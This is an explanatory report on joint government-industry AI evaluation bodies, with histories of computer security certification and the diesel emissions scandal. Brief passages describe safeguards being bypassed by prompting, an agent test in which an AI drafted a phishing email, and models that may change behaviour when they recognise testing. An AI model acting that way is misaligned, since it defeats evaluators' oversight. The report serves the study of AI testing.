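# Joint industry and government bodies for testing AI models: how they set shared protocols and where they failed

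## What a joint evaluation body does and how to judge one

A joint evaluation body is a committee, consortium or network in which government and industry together draft, run or agree on tests of a technology. It usually produces an evaluation protocol, a written procedure that sets out what to test, on which version, with what access, how to score the results and whom to tell. Governments and companies worked this way on computer security and car emissions long before they did so on AI. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley in November 2023, a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognised that they should work together on testing the next generation of models. Most of the effort since then has gone into frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

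Two public institutes do much of the government side of this work, and both have changed their names. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out a focus on bias. A year earlier, the institute had tested models for bias and found that they steered teenagers from poorer families away from careers in diplomacy. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, therefore exaggerated a little when he promised in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

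The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and set out its new tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Its role stayed "more or less the same", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on NIST's *Center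 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still signs voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations and helps industry write voluntary standards.

### How people test an AI model

The meaning of "evaluation" varies in this field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 guide to trials with human participants, treats it as an umbrella term and notes that people often use it to mean only benchmarks, which are one kind of test. The British institute, writing as the AI Safety Institute (2024), listed four kinds of evaluation, and its list still covers most of what testers do.

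A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. The institute gave 101 microbiology questions to a series of models, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A more recent benchmark, DualChem, from CAISSI and the company Scale AI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which got about half the questions right overall, with the best scoring about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Benchmarks are quick and cover many topics, but in little depth. They also become less reliable over time, because developers train models on text that may include the questions. Scale therefore withheld DualChem's data from developers, making it a held-out test set.

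Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The testers are usually people, often experts in the danger concerned, and they change their approach as they go, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. In the British institute's early work with the company Faculty AI, users got past models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Such an exercise doesn't show whether the harmful text would help anyone cause harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a 2026 paper on harmful uplift, argues that red teamers stop as soon as the text appears and rarely check what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

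Uplift studies supply that missing comparison. The AI Security Institute likens its own to randomised controlled trials. Representative users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt a task with AI, and researchers measure whether it improves their performance. To measure this, they need a comparison group that works without the model. In 2024 the institute reported that language models might help novices with a limited number of cyber-attack tasks. This was a reasonable first look but weak evidence of uplift, because it relied on expert judgement and nobody had measured how people performed unaided.

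The last kind of test covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through tools such as web browsers. In one early demonstration by the research organisation METR, testers told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details and gave it no other information. The agent researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but got stuck setting up an account to send it from. Results of this kind depend heavily on the scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. The response format matters too. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a 2026 study of test conditions, reports a difference of about 5 to 20 percentage points in measured safety between formats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of open research problems, discusses a further problem, which is that some systems may change their behaviour once they recognise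 that they are being tested.

### Two honest testers, two failure rates

Suppose testers A and B both want to measure how often a model helps with crime. They test the same version of it, and neither has a reason to cheat.

A writes 100 plainly criminal requests, sends each to the model once, and counts a failure only if the answer would work. The model gives a working answer 2% of the time, so A reports a 2% failure rate.

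B also has 100 requests. Eighty are plainly criminal, like A's, and the other 20 are borderline questions with an innocent reading, which the model always answers. B tries each request ten times and marks it as failed if the model answers even once. B also marks more strictly than A, counting anything short of a refusal as an answer, even a vague reply. The model gives such an answer in 5% of tries on the criminal requests, so the chance of at least one in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Around 32 of the 80 criminal requests therefore fail, as do all 20 borderline ones, and B reports a failure rate of 52%.

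| Method | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| A's method: one try, only working answers count | 2% |
| The same, with ten tries per request | 18% |
| The same, with vague answers counted too | 40% |
| The same, with 20 borderline requests swapped in (B's method) | 52% |

These numbers are invented, but real ones move in the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reused 160 prompts on which earlier researchers, trying each prompt once, had reported a 31% failure rate for Llama 2 7B Chat, an old and small model. They tried each prompt 50 times, at a setting that makes the answers more random, and counted a failure if the model failed at least once. The rate was 83%, though they used a different grader from the earlier team, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They also read the prompts and judged that only one of ten meant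 to draw out breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly would.

Grading errors can also distort the measured failure rate. If a model's true failure rate is α, and the grader catches a share T of the real failures and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless answers, the measured rate will average Tα + F(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The 60% figure results if the grader catches 90% of that model's failures and flags 30% of its harmless answers. For the 46% figure, the shares work out to 76% and 16%.

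A and B usually can't convert their results afterwards. A model that always answers two of A's requests and never answers the other 98 also scores 2% on one try, and it still scores 2% after ten. A can't tell from the average which sort of model it tested. The testers would need a log of every attempt to find out, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often don't even make clear how they computed the rate.

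This is why people want a shared protocol, settled before anyone runs the test. The *Singapore Consensus* lists what evaluators should document, and a protocol could cover the same items: the system version, the environment, the task, how the testers tried to elicit the behaviour, and what counted as success. Some published results already include some of these details. The testing company Gray Swan reports how often an attacker got hidden instructions past a model "within 15 attacks", and even a short news item, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, includes that detail. Agreeing on a method guarantees only that results are comparable. If A and B both adopted B's borderline questions, they would get the same number, but it would still be a poor measure of how often the model helps criminals.

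### From draft to enforcement

A body can announce a new protocol long before anything changes for a product, so it helps to distinguish four stages. The first is drafting, which is the easy part. The second is adoption, when the parties the protocol is meant for start to use it, whether or not a law requires them to. The third is testing, when testers apply it to a product that customers have or soon will have. The fourth is enforcement, when someone with authority imposes a consequence, such as a fine or a refused certificate, on a company that ignores the protocol or fails the test.

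Much of the written common practice for AI testing is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), a first public draft open for comment until 31 March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The draft covers automated benchmarks, and its adoption is voluntary. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of national AI institutes, left red teaming and agent tests out of its best-practice document, though it thought much of the advice would also apply to agents. Drafting has therefore gone furthest on the tests that are easiest to standardise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, finds that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are few and lack standardisation.

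The stages need not come in order. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, without a settled public protocol. NIST's guidance on benchmarks was still a draft, and its comment period had only just closed. Tests can have some effect without enforcement, since a developer may fix what the testers find. But an institute without enforcement powers can only advise. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it was "not a regulator", that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it was not responsible for developers' decisions to release.

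### Four questions to ask of any such body

The first thing to find out about a joint evaluation body is who belongs to it. The number of members isn't enough to go on, because a body with hundreds may leave the drafting to a few, and one with two may leave out everyone affected by the results. It also helps to know who chose the members and whether any of them could object to a test without losing business.

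Another criterion is authority: whether the body can compel a company to hand over a model or has to ask, and who decides what happens after a bad result. A voluntary body may still have some influence if a customer or regulator relies on its findings, so the charter doesn't always show how much authority a body has.

Information sharing covers what testers may see, what they may tell other members and what they may publish. The rules cut both ways. The AI Safety Institute kept the details of its methods confidential, on the ground that companies could otherwise game the tests, and planned to publish only a selection of its results. That protects the test, and it also makes the test hard for outsiders to check. (The legal rules on confidentiality are a subject of their own.)

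The last question is whether the parties adopted the protocol, whether anyone applied it, and whether anything happened to those who ignored it. Membership lists and launch statements don't show this. Some bodies have very little public record, and an empty record could mean that the body did nothing or that it worked in private.

### The forms such bodies take

An advisory consortium is the loosest form. A government agency convenes a large number of companies, universities and other organisations, which offer advice and join working groups. NIST's AI consortium had grown to about 280 members by 2026, when the agency dropped "safety" from its name and called for new members on a first-come, first-served basis. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* adds that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

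A standards committee has the narrower job of agreeing on a technical text. Companies usually supply many of the experts. The text is voluntary unless a law gives it weight. Under European law, for example, products that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law once the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal.

In a testing network, several institutes run the same tests and compare results. The international network of AI institutes is the main example. Its members can learn where their methods differ, but each has only the powers its own government gives it.

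A bilateral agreement is between one public body and one developer. In May 2026 CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for pre-release testing, in which an outside party tests a model before customers can use it. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and that kind of access is hard to get in a body with 280 members. But each contract may have its own terms, so several agreements do not make a shared protocol. Terms can also change with the government in power. CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives.

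A code written under a law starts with a duty that legislators impose in general terms. Companies, officials and outside experts then work out what fulfilling it involves. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example. Signing it is optional, but a regulator enforces the underlying duty.

### Why companies help to write the test

The usual argument for including industry is practical. Before release, only the developer has the model, and its engineers know best how to make it perform. Governments are also short of staff. In February 2024, the British institute had about two dozen researchers and said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors should do much of this work, partly because the world should not rely entirely on governments for the expertise, capacity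 and agility it requires.

The standard worry is that industry is drafting its own examination. Brundage and colleagues write of companies "checking their own homework" and point to the poor record of that approach in other industries. Leaked answers are only a small part of the problem. When developers do give outsiders access to non-public information, they typically use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the assessment. A company could stay scrupulously honest about every score and still come out well, because it had a say in which version the testers saw and which findings they printed. (Several of these writers work at organisations that test models, METR and Apollo Research among them, so they have a stake in the remedy. The description of the contracts doesn't depend on it.)

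Excluding the companies would not by itself make the tests independent, though. Most public data on model safety already comes from developers' own testing, as iAfrica notes, and a joint body at least involves someone else in the testing. It matters more which decisions the companies share in. Testers need the developer's help to run a model properly and to obtain a version without safeguards, but not to choose the secret questions, set the pass mark or decide whether to publish a bad result.

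## Computer security evaluation, from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The US Department of Defense set the precedent for government evaluation of commercial computer products. By 1970 the armed forces wanted computers that many people could use at once, including people without clearance for everything on the machine. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to keep a mission secret, and it wanted to handle both on one mainframe. That year an expert task force reported that existing technology could not do this safely.

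The department spent most of the 1970s paying contractors to research and build secure systems. Late in the decade it decided instead to write criteria that computer companies could meet with their own products. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a first-hand account of what followed. Lipner had worked on the Air Force's problem in the early 1970s, reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran a security programme at Microsoft. Companies attended the department's seminars from 1979 and met its experts informally, and an employee of the computer maker Sperry Univac was among the main contributors to the text. The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria came out in August 1983 and soon became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. NIST (1985) dates the final edition to 26 December 1985.

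### The grades from D to A1

The criteria sorted operating systems into seven classes, with the biggest step between C2 and B1. In the C classes, users decide who may read their files, which is called discretionary security. From B1 upwards, the system attaches a label such as "secret" to each file and keeps the contents from anyone without the right clearance, whatever the file's owner wants. This is called mandatory security, and it was the kind the Pentagon cared about most.

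| Class | What it required, roughly | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the class for unevaluated products | – |
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The same, with stricter controls and a log of users' actions | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory controls throughout, and a more disciplined design | 6 |
| B3 | A protective core small enough to analyse and test fully | 5 |
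| A1 | The same, with a mathematical check of the design | 4 |

The Orange Book was written in the expectation that vendors would start at C2, treat B1 as "training wheels" and then move to higher levels. But 60 of the 76 evaluations were at C2 or B1. These counts are sums of Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

### How government evaluators did the work

The evaluations took place at the National Computer Security Center, a new part of the National Security Agency (NSA). Teams from the government and from federally funded research centres examined each product and decided which class it had reached. These teams had not written the criteria and often interpreted them differently from the vendors who had followed the drafting.

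An early draft of the Orange Book named real systems as examples of each class, but the drafters later removed them, so evaluators had only the text to guide them. The draft had listed IBM's access-control product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received only C1. People at the time attributed the lower rating to RACF's lack of a safeguard against old data turning up in new files. IBM's engineers thought the safeguard would slow the system too much. A competing product that had it received a C2 rating.

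IBM could have foreseen that from the text. Other disputes were about what the words meant. For example, C2 required access controls on "named objects", and it was unclear whether a communication channel between two running programs counted as one. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also came to insist on far more design documentation than vendors thought the lower classes required. Vendors hired people to write this documentation, which their own programmers had little use for.

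Vendors gave up on the higher security classes mainly because hardly anyone bought the products. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above, and that year Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and in a Navy experiment with email, a system built around them proved almost unusable. The center settled for the lower C2 class. A 1987 policy required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information, under the slogan "C2 by '92", and completed evaluations rose from four in 1991 to 17 in 1994.

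Lipner concludes that the negatives outweigh the positives, though he credits the Orange Book with pushing major vendors to seek C2 evaluations. The features C2 required are common today, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

The center also accepted only American vendors. Other countries responded by creating their own schemes, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations.

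### What the Common Criteria changed

Governments wrote the Common Criteria, which are also an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), to end that duplication. They replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart at the end of the 1990s. The Common Criteria separate security features from the depth of checking, which the Orange Book had bundled into a single grade. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the book's thirtieth anniversary, calls these bundles well thought out but also a problem, because they did not suit other uses.

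The features come from one of two documents. A protection profile lists the requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, and a government agency or another group of users can write one. A security target describes what one product does and where people will use it, and the vendor has to write it. The target doesn't have to follow a protection profile.

The evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7, indicates how deeply a product was checked. A higher level means more evidence that the product meets its requirements, but the requirements themselves may still be poor. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs a program that turns the screen black, when a vendor could get an EAL4 certificate for one that reliably turns it red.

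Private laboratories took over most of the testing from government staff. *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how this worked in the United States. A vendor chose one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiated the price with it. NIST accredited the laboratories and reviewed them every year. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and NIST founded in 1997, employed validators to check each laboratory's work before NIAP issued a certificate. NIAP published its validation report, but the laboratory's fuller evaluation report stayed confidential.

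Mutual recognition spared vendors a second evaluation. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to accept one another's certificates up to EAL4. By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 members, according to GAO. Nine issued certificates, and the other 13 had only agreed to accept them.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4, step by step

Windows 2000 received the best-known certificate of the period in October 2002, and NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes the evaluation.

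Microsoft first had to set out its claims in a security target. Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification explains that the target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which had replaced the old C2 requirements. The company aimed for EAL4, plus an extra requirement on how it fixed flaws. It then hired and paid SAIC, a contractor that ran an accredited laboratory, to do the evaluation. The Aerospace Corporation was the validator.

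SAIC had access to extensive paperwork, including design details and Microsoft's vulnerability assessment, test plans and test results. It installed the system in five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller (a server that manages the other machines' log-ins). It ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on all five, but each of Microsoft's manual tests on only one. SAIC also wrote its own tests, partly for areas it thought Microsoft had missed or covered poorly. Much of this work checked whether features such as access control and session locking behaved as Microsoft's documents described.

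The certificate applied to three editions of Windows 2000 with a particular service pack and one further patch. It assumed that the system would run in what NIAP describes as "a relatively benign environment". In that environment, all users are authorised for the level of information on the system, though some may try to get round the controls. The administrators are honest and competent, a single management runs the whole network, and outsiders can't get at the machines. The protection profile, which Shapiro quotes, covers "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security but excludes determined attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents.

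From this, Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, advised buyers not to connect the system to the internet, not to run email, and not to install software unless they completely trusted its developer. Few buyers of an operating system could have followed this advice. When a correspondent pointed out that the profile also contains the phrase "moderate level of risk", Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, attributed the wording to "grade inflation" among people who feared that security would otherwise look impossibly hard.

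He also objected to the level, EAL4, which he compared to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. He went too far when he wrote that such an evaluation need not examine the software at all. The certificate's entry in a public database, sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, lists the Common Criteria components ADV_IMP.1, under which evaluators examine a selected part of the source code, and AVA_VLA.2, under which they look for vulnerabilities independently of the vendor. Microsoft (2002) exaggerated in the other direction when it advertised "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level".

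The objection about attackers is stronger, and Microsoft's announcement didn't mention the assumptions. Shapiro had a stake in the argument because he was building a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7. But he also conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) replied that people often overstate what an assurance level claims about security. This is a fair defence of the standard, and NIAP's report stated that it was neither an endorsement nor a warranty, but some of the overstatement came from Microsoft itself.

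### What an evaluation cost and what it found

GAO collected costs and durations from laboratories for evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4. The scales of its charts end at $350,000 and 25 months, so no evaluation in the sample exceeded those figures. Two years earlier, Jean Schaffer, then NIAP's director, had given a higher maximum cost. According to *Common Criteria* (Shostack, 2004), she put EAL2 at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and EAL4 at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years.

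Vendors and laboratories also measured evaluation time differently. Laboratories counted from when the contract was signed to the end of testing. Vendors counted from when they decided to seek an evaluation to when they received the certificate, which included an average of about six months to prepare the documents. Software can change a good deal in that time, and ten of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the products on the list were not the latest versions.

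It is hard to say what this spending achieved, because NIAP had never collected data on the flaws that evaluations found and fixed. Its officials blamed nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. Their estimates are hard to reconcile. Schaffer said in 2004 that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products, whereas officials told GAO in 2006 that nearly all products had software flaws, with two or three fixes on average. The two statements may refer to different kinds of flaw, but nobody could check without the laboratories' records. A vendor could also drop a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it.

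### When the vendor chooses the laboratory

According to Schaffer, every product evaluated up to 2004 was approved. Shostack's explanation is that a vendor could keep submitting fixes until its product passed, and only the final report was published. The perfect pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the laboratories were lenient.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, gave a better reason for suspicion. He argued that the trouble lay in letting companies choose who examined them. A vendor wants its certificate quickly and cheaply, so it has reason to pick the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, and strict laboratories lose business. The customers who will rely on the certificate have no say in the choice.

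Mutual recognition makes this worse, because a certificate from the most lenient laboratory in any issuing country is accepted in all the others. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade magazine GCN (2007) that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Shapiro told the magazine that vendors were already going to a second evaluator if the first did not give them what they wanted. Neither man gave names or figures, and such claims were hard to test because the evaluations were confidential. Shapiro did not blame the laboratories as such. He wanted vendors to let customers see the full evidence, including the source code, so that they could confirm a result themselves.

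Accreditation and NIAP's validators were supposed to ensure that the laboratories evaluated products properly. But NIAP lost about ten validators in the 2005 fiscal year, and training a new one took one to two years. By February 2006, NIAP had 142 products in evaluation.

Fifteen of the 18 agencies told GAO that they had benefited from products evaluated under the scheme, and 11 said that the availability of these products helped with purchasing decisions. Officials at six of the seven vendors that GAO visited thought that evaluation had improved how they developed software. Smith, a former evaluation engineer cited in *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007), had no doubt that evaluations produced more secure products. He asked whether vendors got enough for their money, since nobody benefits if they stay away. atsec (2006), an accredited laboratory and so an interested party, replied to GAO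 that its own evaluations already dealt with some of the problems.

Most of this is the opinion of people inside the scheme. Lipner, however, reports that when independent researchers began finding security flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. He gives no figures, but resistance to attack is presumably what a buyer of a security certificate wants.

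### Purchasing rules and the supply of certificates

Vendors kept paying for evaluations in large part because the US government was a customer. From 1 July 2002, federal policy required agencies to buy only evaluated commercial security products for national security systems, which hold classified information or serve military and intelligence work. Agencies could get deferrals case by case. According to GAO, about 20 evaluated products were available in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006. *U.S. Common Criteria Evaluation & Validation Scheme (CCEVS) Update* (Dale, 2006) reports 154 certificates by that August, about twice the number of evaluations the Orange Book's center completed in 15 years. The comparison is loose because the new list covered many more kinds of product.

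The purchasing rule served as enforcement because a vendor without a certificate risked losing the sale, though nobody would fine it. The rule did little to persuade vendors that the test was worthwhile. "We're just going through the motions," Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at Symantec, told GCN. Microsoft continued to get its products certified, and its *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+* later announced that both had passed evaluation by the same laboratory.

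The government's purchasing power had already proved limited under the Orange Book. The government could get C2 evaluations because vendors could submit operating systems they were selling anyway, but it was too small a market to make them build B3 systems that no one else wanted.

Vendors also felt they had too little say in the test. NIST had a history of working with industry, but in 2002 it handed the running of NIAP to the NSA. Companies formed a forum to deal with the governments, but Higaki was disappointed with the results. He wanted vendors to have "a seat at the table", or at least a formal way to contribute.

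### The 2014 reform and the European scheme

The member countries eventually concluded that detailed examinations with extensive design documents brought no benefit. They turned to profiles that narrowly specify a product's security features and the tests that check them. In March 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, like the one Windows 2000 went through, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

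A new recognition arrangement formalised this approach the same year. Members now recognise one another's certificates mainly for products that laboratories have tested against a collaborative protection profile, which vendors, laboratories and governments write together. Without such a profile, recognition generally stops at EAL2. The reform gives vendors the say that Higaki had asked for. It should also make shopping around for a lenient laboratory less useful, because the profile settles more of the testing in advance. But the vendor still chooses and pays the laboratory, and a narrow, published test is easier to prepare for, a weakness that carmakers have exploited.

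The Common Criteria remain the main international standard for certifying the security of computer products. According to Lipner, 17 countries conducted evaluations under them by 2015, and nine more accepted the results. The European Union has since based its own voluntary certification scheme, the EUCC, on the standard. The scheme has applied since February 2025 and has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ mainly in how capable an attacker the product has to withstand. A European buyer can therefore get an idea of that capability from the level, while a buyer of Windows 2000 had to look for it in the protection profile.

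## The car emissions test and the Volkswagen scandal

A new car model can't go on sale in the European Union until it has passed an official emissions test, whereas a computer company needed a Common Criteria certificate only if it sold to governments. The test covers several pollutants, including carbon dioxide (CO2) and nitrogen oxides (NOx). CO2 warms the climate, and a car emits it in proportion to the fuel it burns, so the CO2 result also gives the official fuel consumption. NOx irritates the lungs, and diesel engines emit far more of it than petrol engines.

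By 2015 the official figures for cars' CO2 and NOx emissions were badly wrong. Carmakers had lowered their CO2 figures mostly by using loopholes in the rules. Many had also tuned their diesel cars to produce low NOx results on the test, and Volkswagen had gone further and used software to cheat.

### Who wrote the test

Some of the rules come from the United Nations, where governments vote on common vehicle regulations at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). Manufacturers' associations have no vote, but they take part in the working groups and supply data and drafts. The EU then decides in its own laws which test to require and what limits to set.

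Until 2017 the EU required the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), which presents a European Parliament committee's findings after the scandal, describes the test. The car started cold, in a room at 20 to 30 °C, went through four identical rounds of slow town driving and finished with one faster stretch. A fixed pattern makes results comparable between laboratories, which is hard to achieve on a busy road. But the EU had last updated the NEDC in 1997, the test put little load on the engine, and every carmaker knew the pattern in advance.

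A 2007 regulation required cars to stay within the limits "in normal use", not just during the test. It also required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to revise the test if it no longer reflected emissions on the road.

### Flattering results within the rules

A car tested on rollers meets no wind, so the laboratory has to set the rollers to imitate the resistance of a real road. The settings were based on figures called road-load coefficients, which the manufacturer supplied. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which independent testers measured higher road loads than manufacturers had submitted. Regulators did not verify the submitted figures, and the public could not see them.

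The procedure also gave laboratories some leeway in running the test. For example, it allowed a range of starting temperatures, and an engine that starts at 29 °C burns slightly less fuel than one that starts at 21 °C. Air conditioning and entertainment systems, which use energy on real journeys, stayed off. Of the earlier studies that Tietge and colleagues reviewed, one attributed more than half of the gap between official and real CO2 emissions to tolerances like these, and another attributed more than a third of it to road loads. The two estimates can't safely be added together because they used different methods, but both studies attributed most of the gap to the test rather than to drivers.

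Tietge and most of his co-authors worked for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that had tracked this gap since 2012. For the 2016 edition they gathered fuel records for about 1 million cars from 13 sources in seven countries. The sources included fuel cards, leasing companies, motoring magazines and websites where drivers log every refuelling. They compared each car's real consumption with the official value and found that the average gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015.

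All 13 sources showed the gap growing. People who log their fuel may not be typical drivers, which could distort the size of the gap, but this would explain the growth only if they had become steadily less typical. Faster driving does not explain the growth either. On the German website Spritmonitor.de, drivers who described themselves as speedy had a gap about eight percentage points above that of balanced drivers, but their share of the distance driven hardly changed, and the gap widened for careful drivers too.

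A third objection is that the percentage gap would rise as official figures fell even if cars always exceeded those figures by a fixed amount. In the Spritmonitor.de data, the excess was 13 grams per kilometre in 2001. If it had stayed at 13 grams, the gap would have reached 11% by 2015, but it was 40%. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were tuning each new generation to the test.

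The trend is therefore well supported, but the exact level is uncertain. Estimates for 2015 ranged from 28% to 61% across sources, partly because some fleets contained many plug-in hybrids, which do particularly badly on this comparison.

| Year | Official CO2 of new cars (g/km) | Estimate for the road (g/km) | Gap, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 183 | 8% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2015 | 120 | 167 | 40% |

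The table uses Tietge and colleagues' averages for new cars in the EU, with road estimates based on Spritmonitor.de. In 2009 the EU introduced binding CO2 targets, with penalties for carmakers that missed them. Official emissions had been falling by 1% a year, and after that they fell by about 4% a year. The industry met its 2015 target two years early, but emissions on the road hardly changed after 2010.

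The CO2 test failed to measure how much fuel a car used, even though it had succeeded at all four stages from draft to enforcement. Governments had agreed on it, every manufacturer used it, laboratories applied it to every new model, and penalties depended on the results. Adoption and enforcement show that people take a protocol seriously, but not whether its results are true. Checking the results requires measuring the same thing in another way, as the ICCT did with fuel records. The penalties probably made the test less accurate, because they gave carmakers a stronger reason to lower the official number by whatever means was cheapest.

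### One certificate, 28 authorities

The procedure for approving cars gave nobody much reason to look harder. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019) explains how it works. Each EU country has a type-approval authority, which certifies that a prototype meets the EU's rules. The authority accredits testing companies, called technical services, which run the tests at their own facilities or the carmaker's. A certificate from one country is valid in all the others.

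Carmakers chose and paid the technical service, much as software vendors chose and paid their laboratories. But in the car industry the public authorities also competed. There were 28 at the time, and they differed in their fees, their expertise and how they read the same rules. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, a manufacturer was in principle free to go to whichever was cheapest and most flexible. If one authority turned a car down, no effective system prevented the company from applying to another. Only the authority that had issued a certificate could effectively withdraw it, so a country with strict officials still had to accept cars that a lenient one had approved. The rules allowed carmakers to shop around, but the inquiry's conclusions don't include a count of how often they did.

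The evidence on how little the authorities checked is better. Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil* summarises what the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourgish authorities told the inquiry. Transport & Environment is a campaign group, but the inquiry reached the same conclusion about every country, finding that before September 2015 no authority or technical service had run any test other than the NEDC when approving a car.

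### The road tests in California

European researchers had known since about 2004 that diesel cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. Studies from 2010 onwards, some by the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, confirmed this. Average emissions were typically two to four times the legal limit. Most experts blamed the outdated test cycle.

The ICCT wanted to use diesel cars that European companies sold in America to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the testing. The American limit was 44 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, while Europe allowed 180 and later 80. The award for the work was only about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who were among the testers.

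Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, describe their tests of three cars in 2013. They first checked each car for engine faults and found none. They then drove the cars with portable instruments on board over five routes in California: a motorway, three city centres and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. They ran two of the three cars through the official American test cycle at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, which also let them compare the portable instruments with the laboratory's.

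| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, but about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

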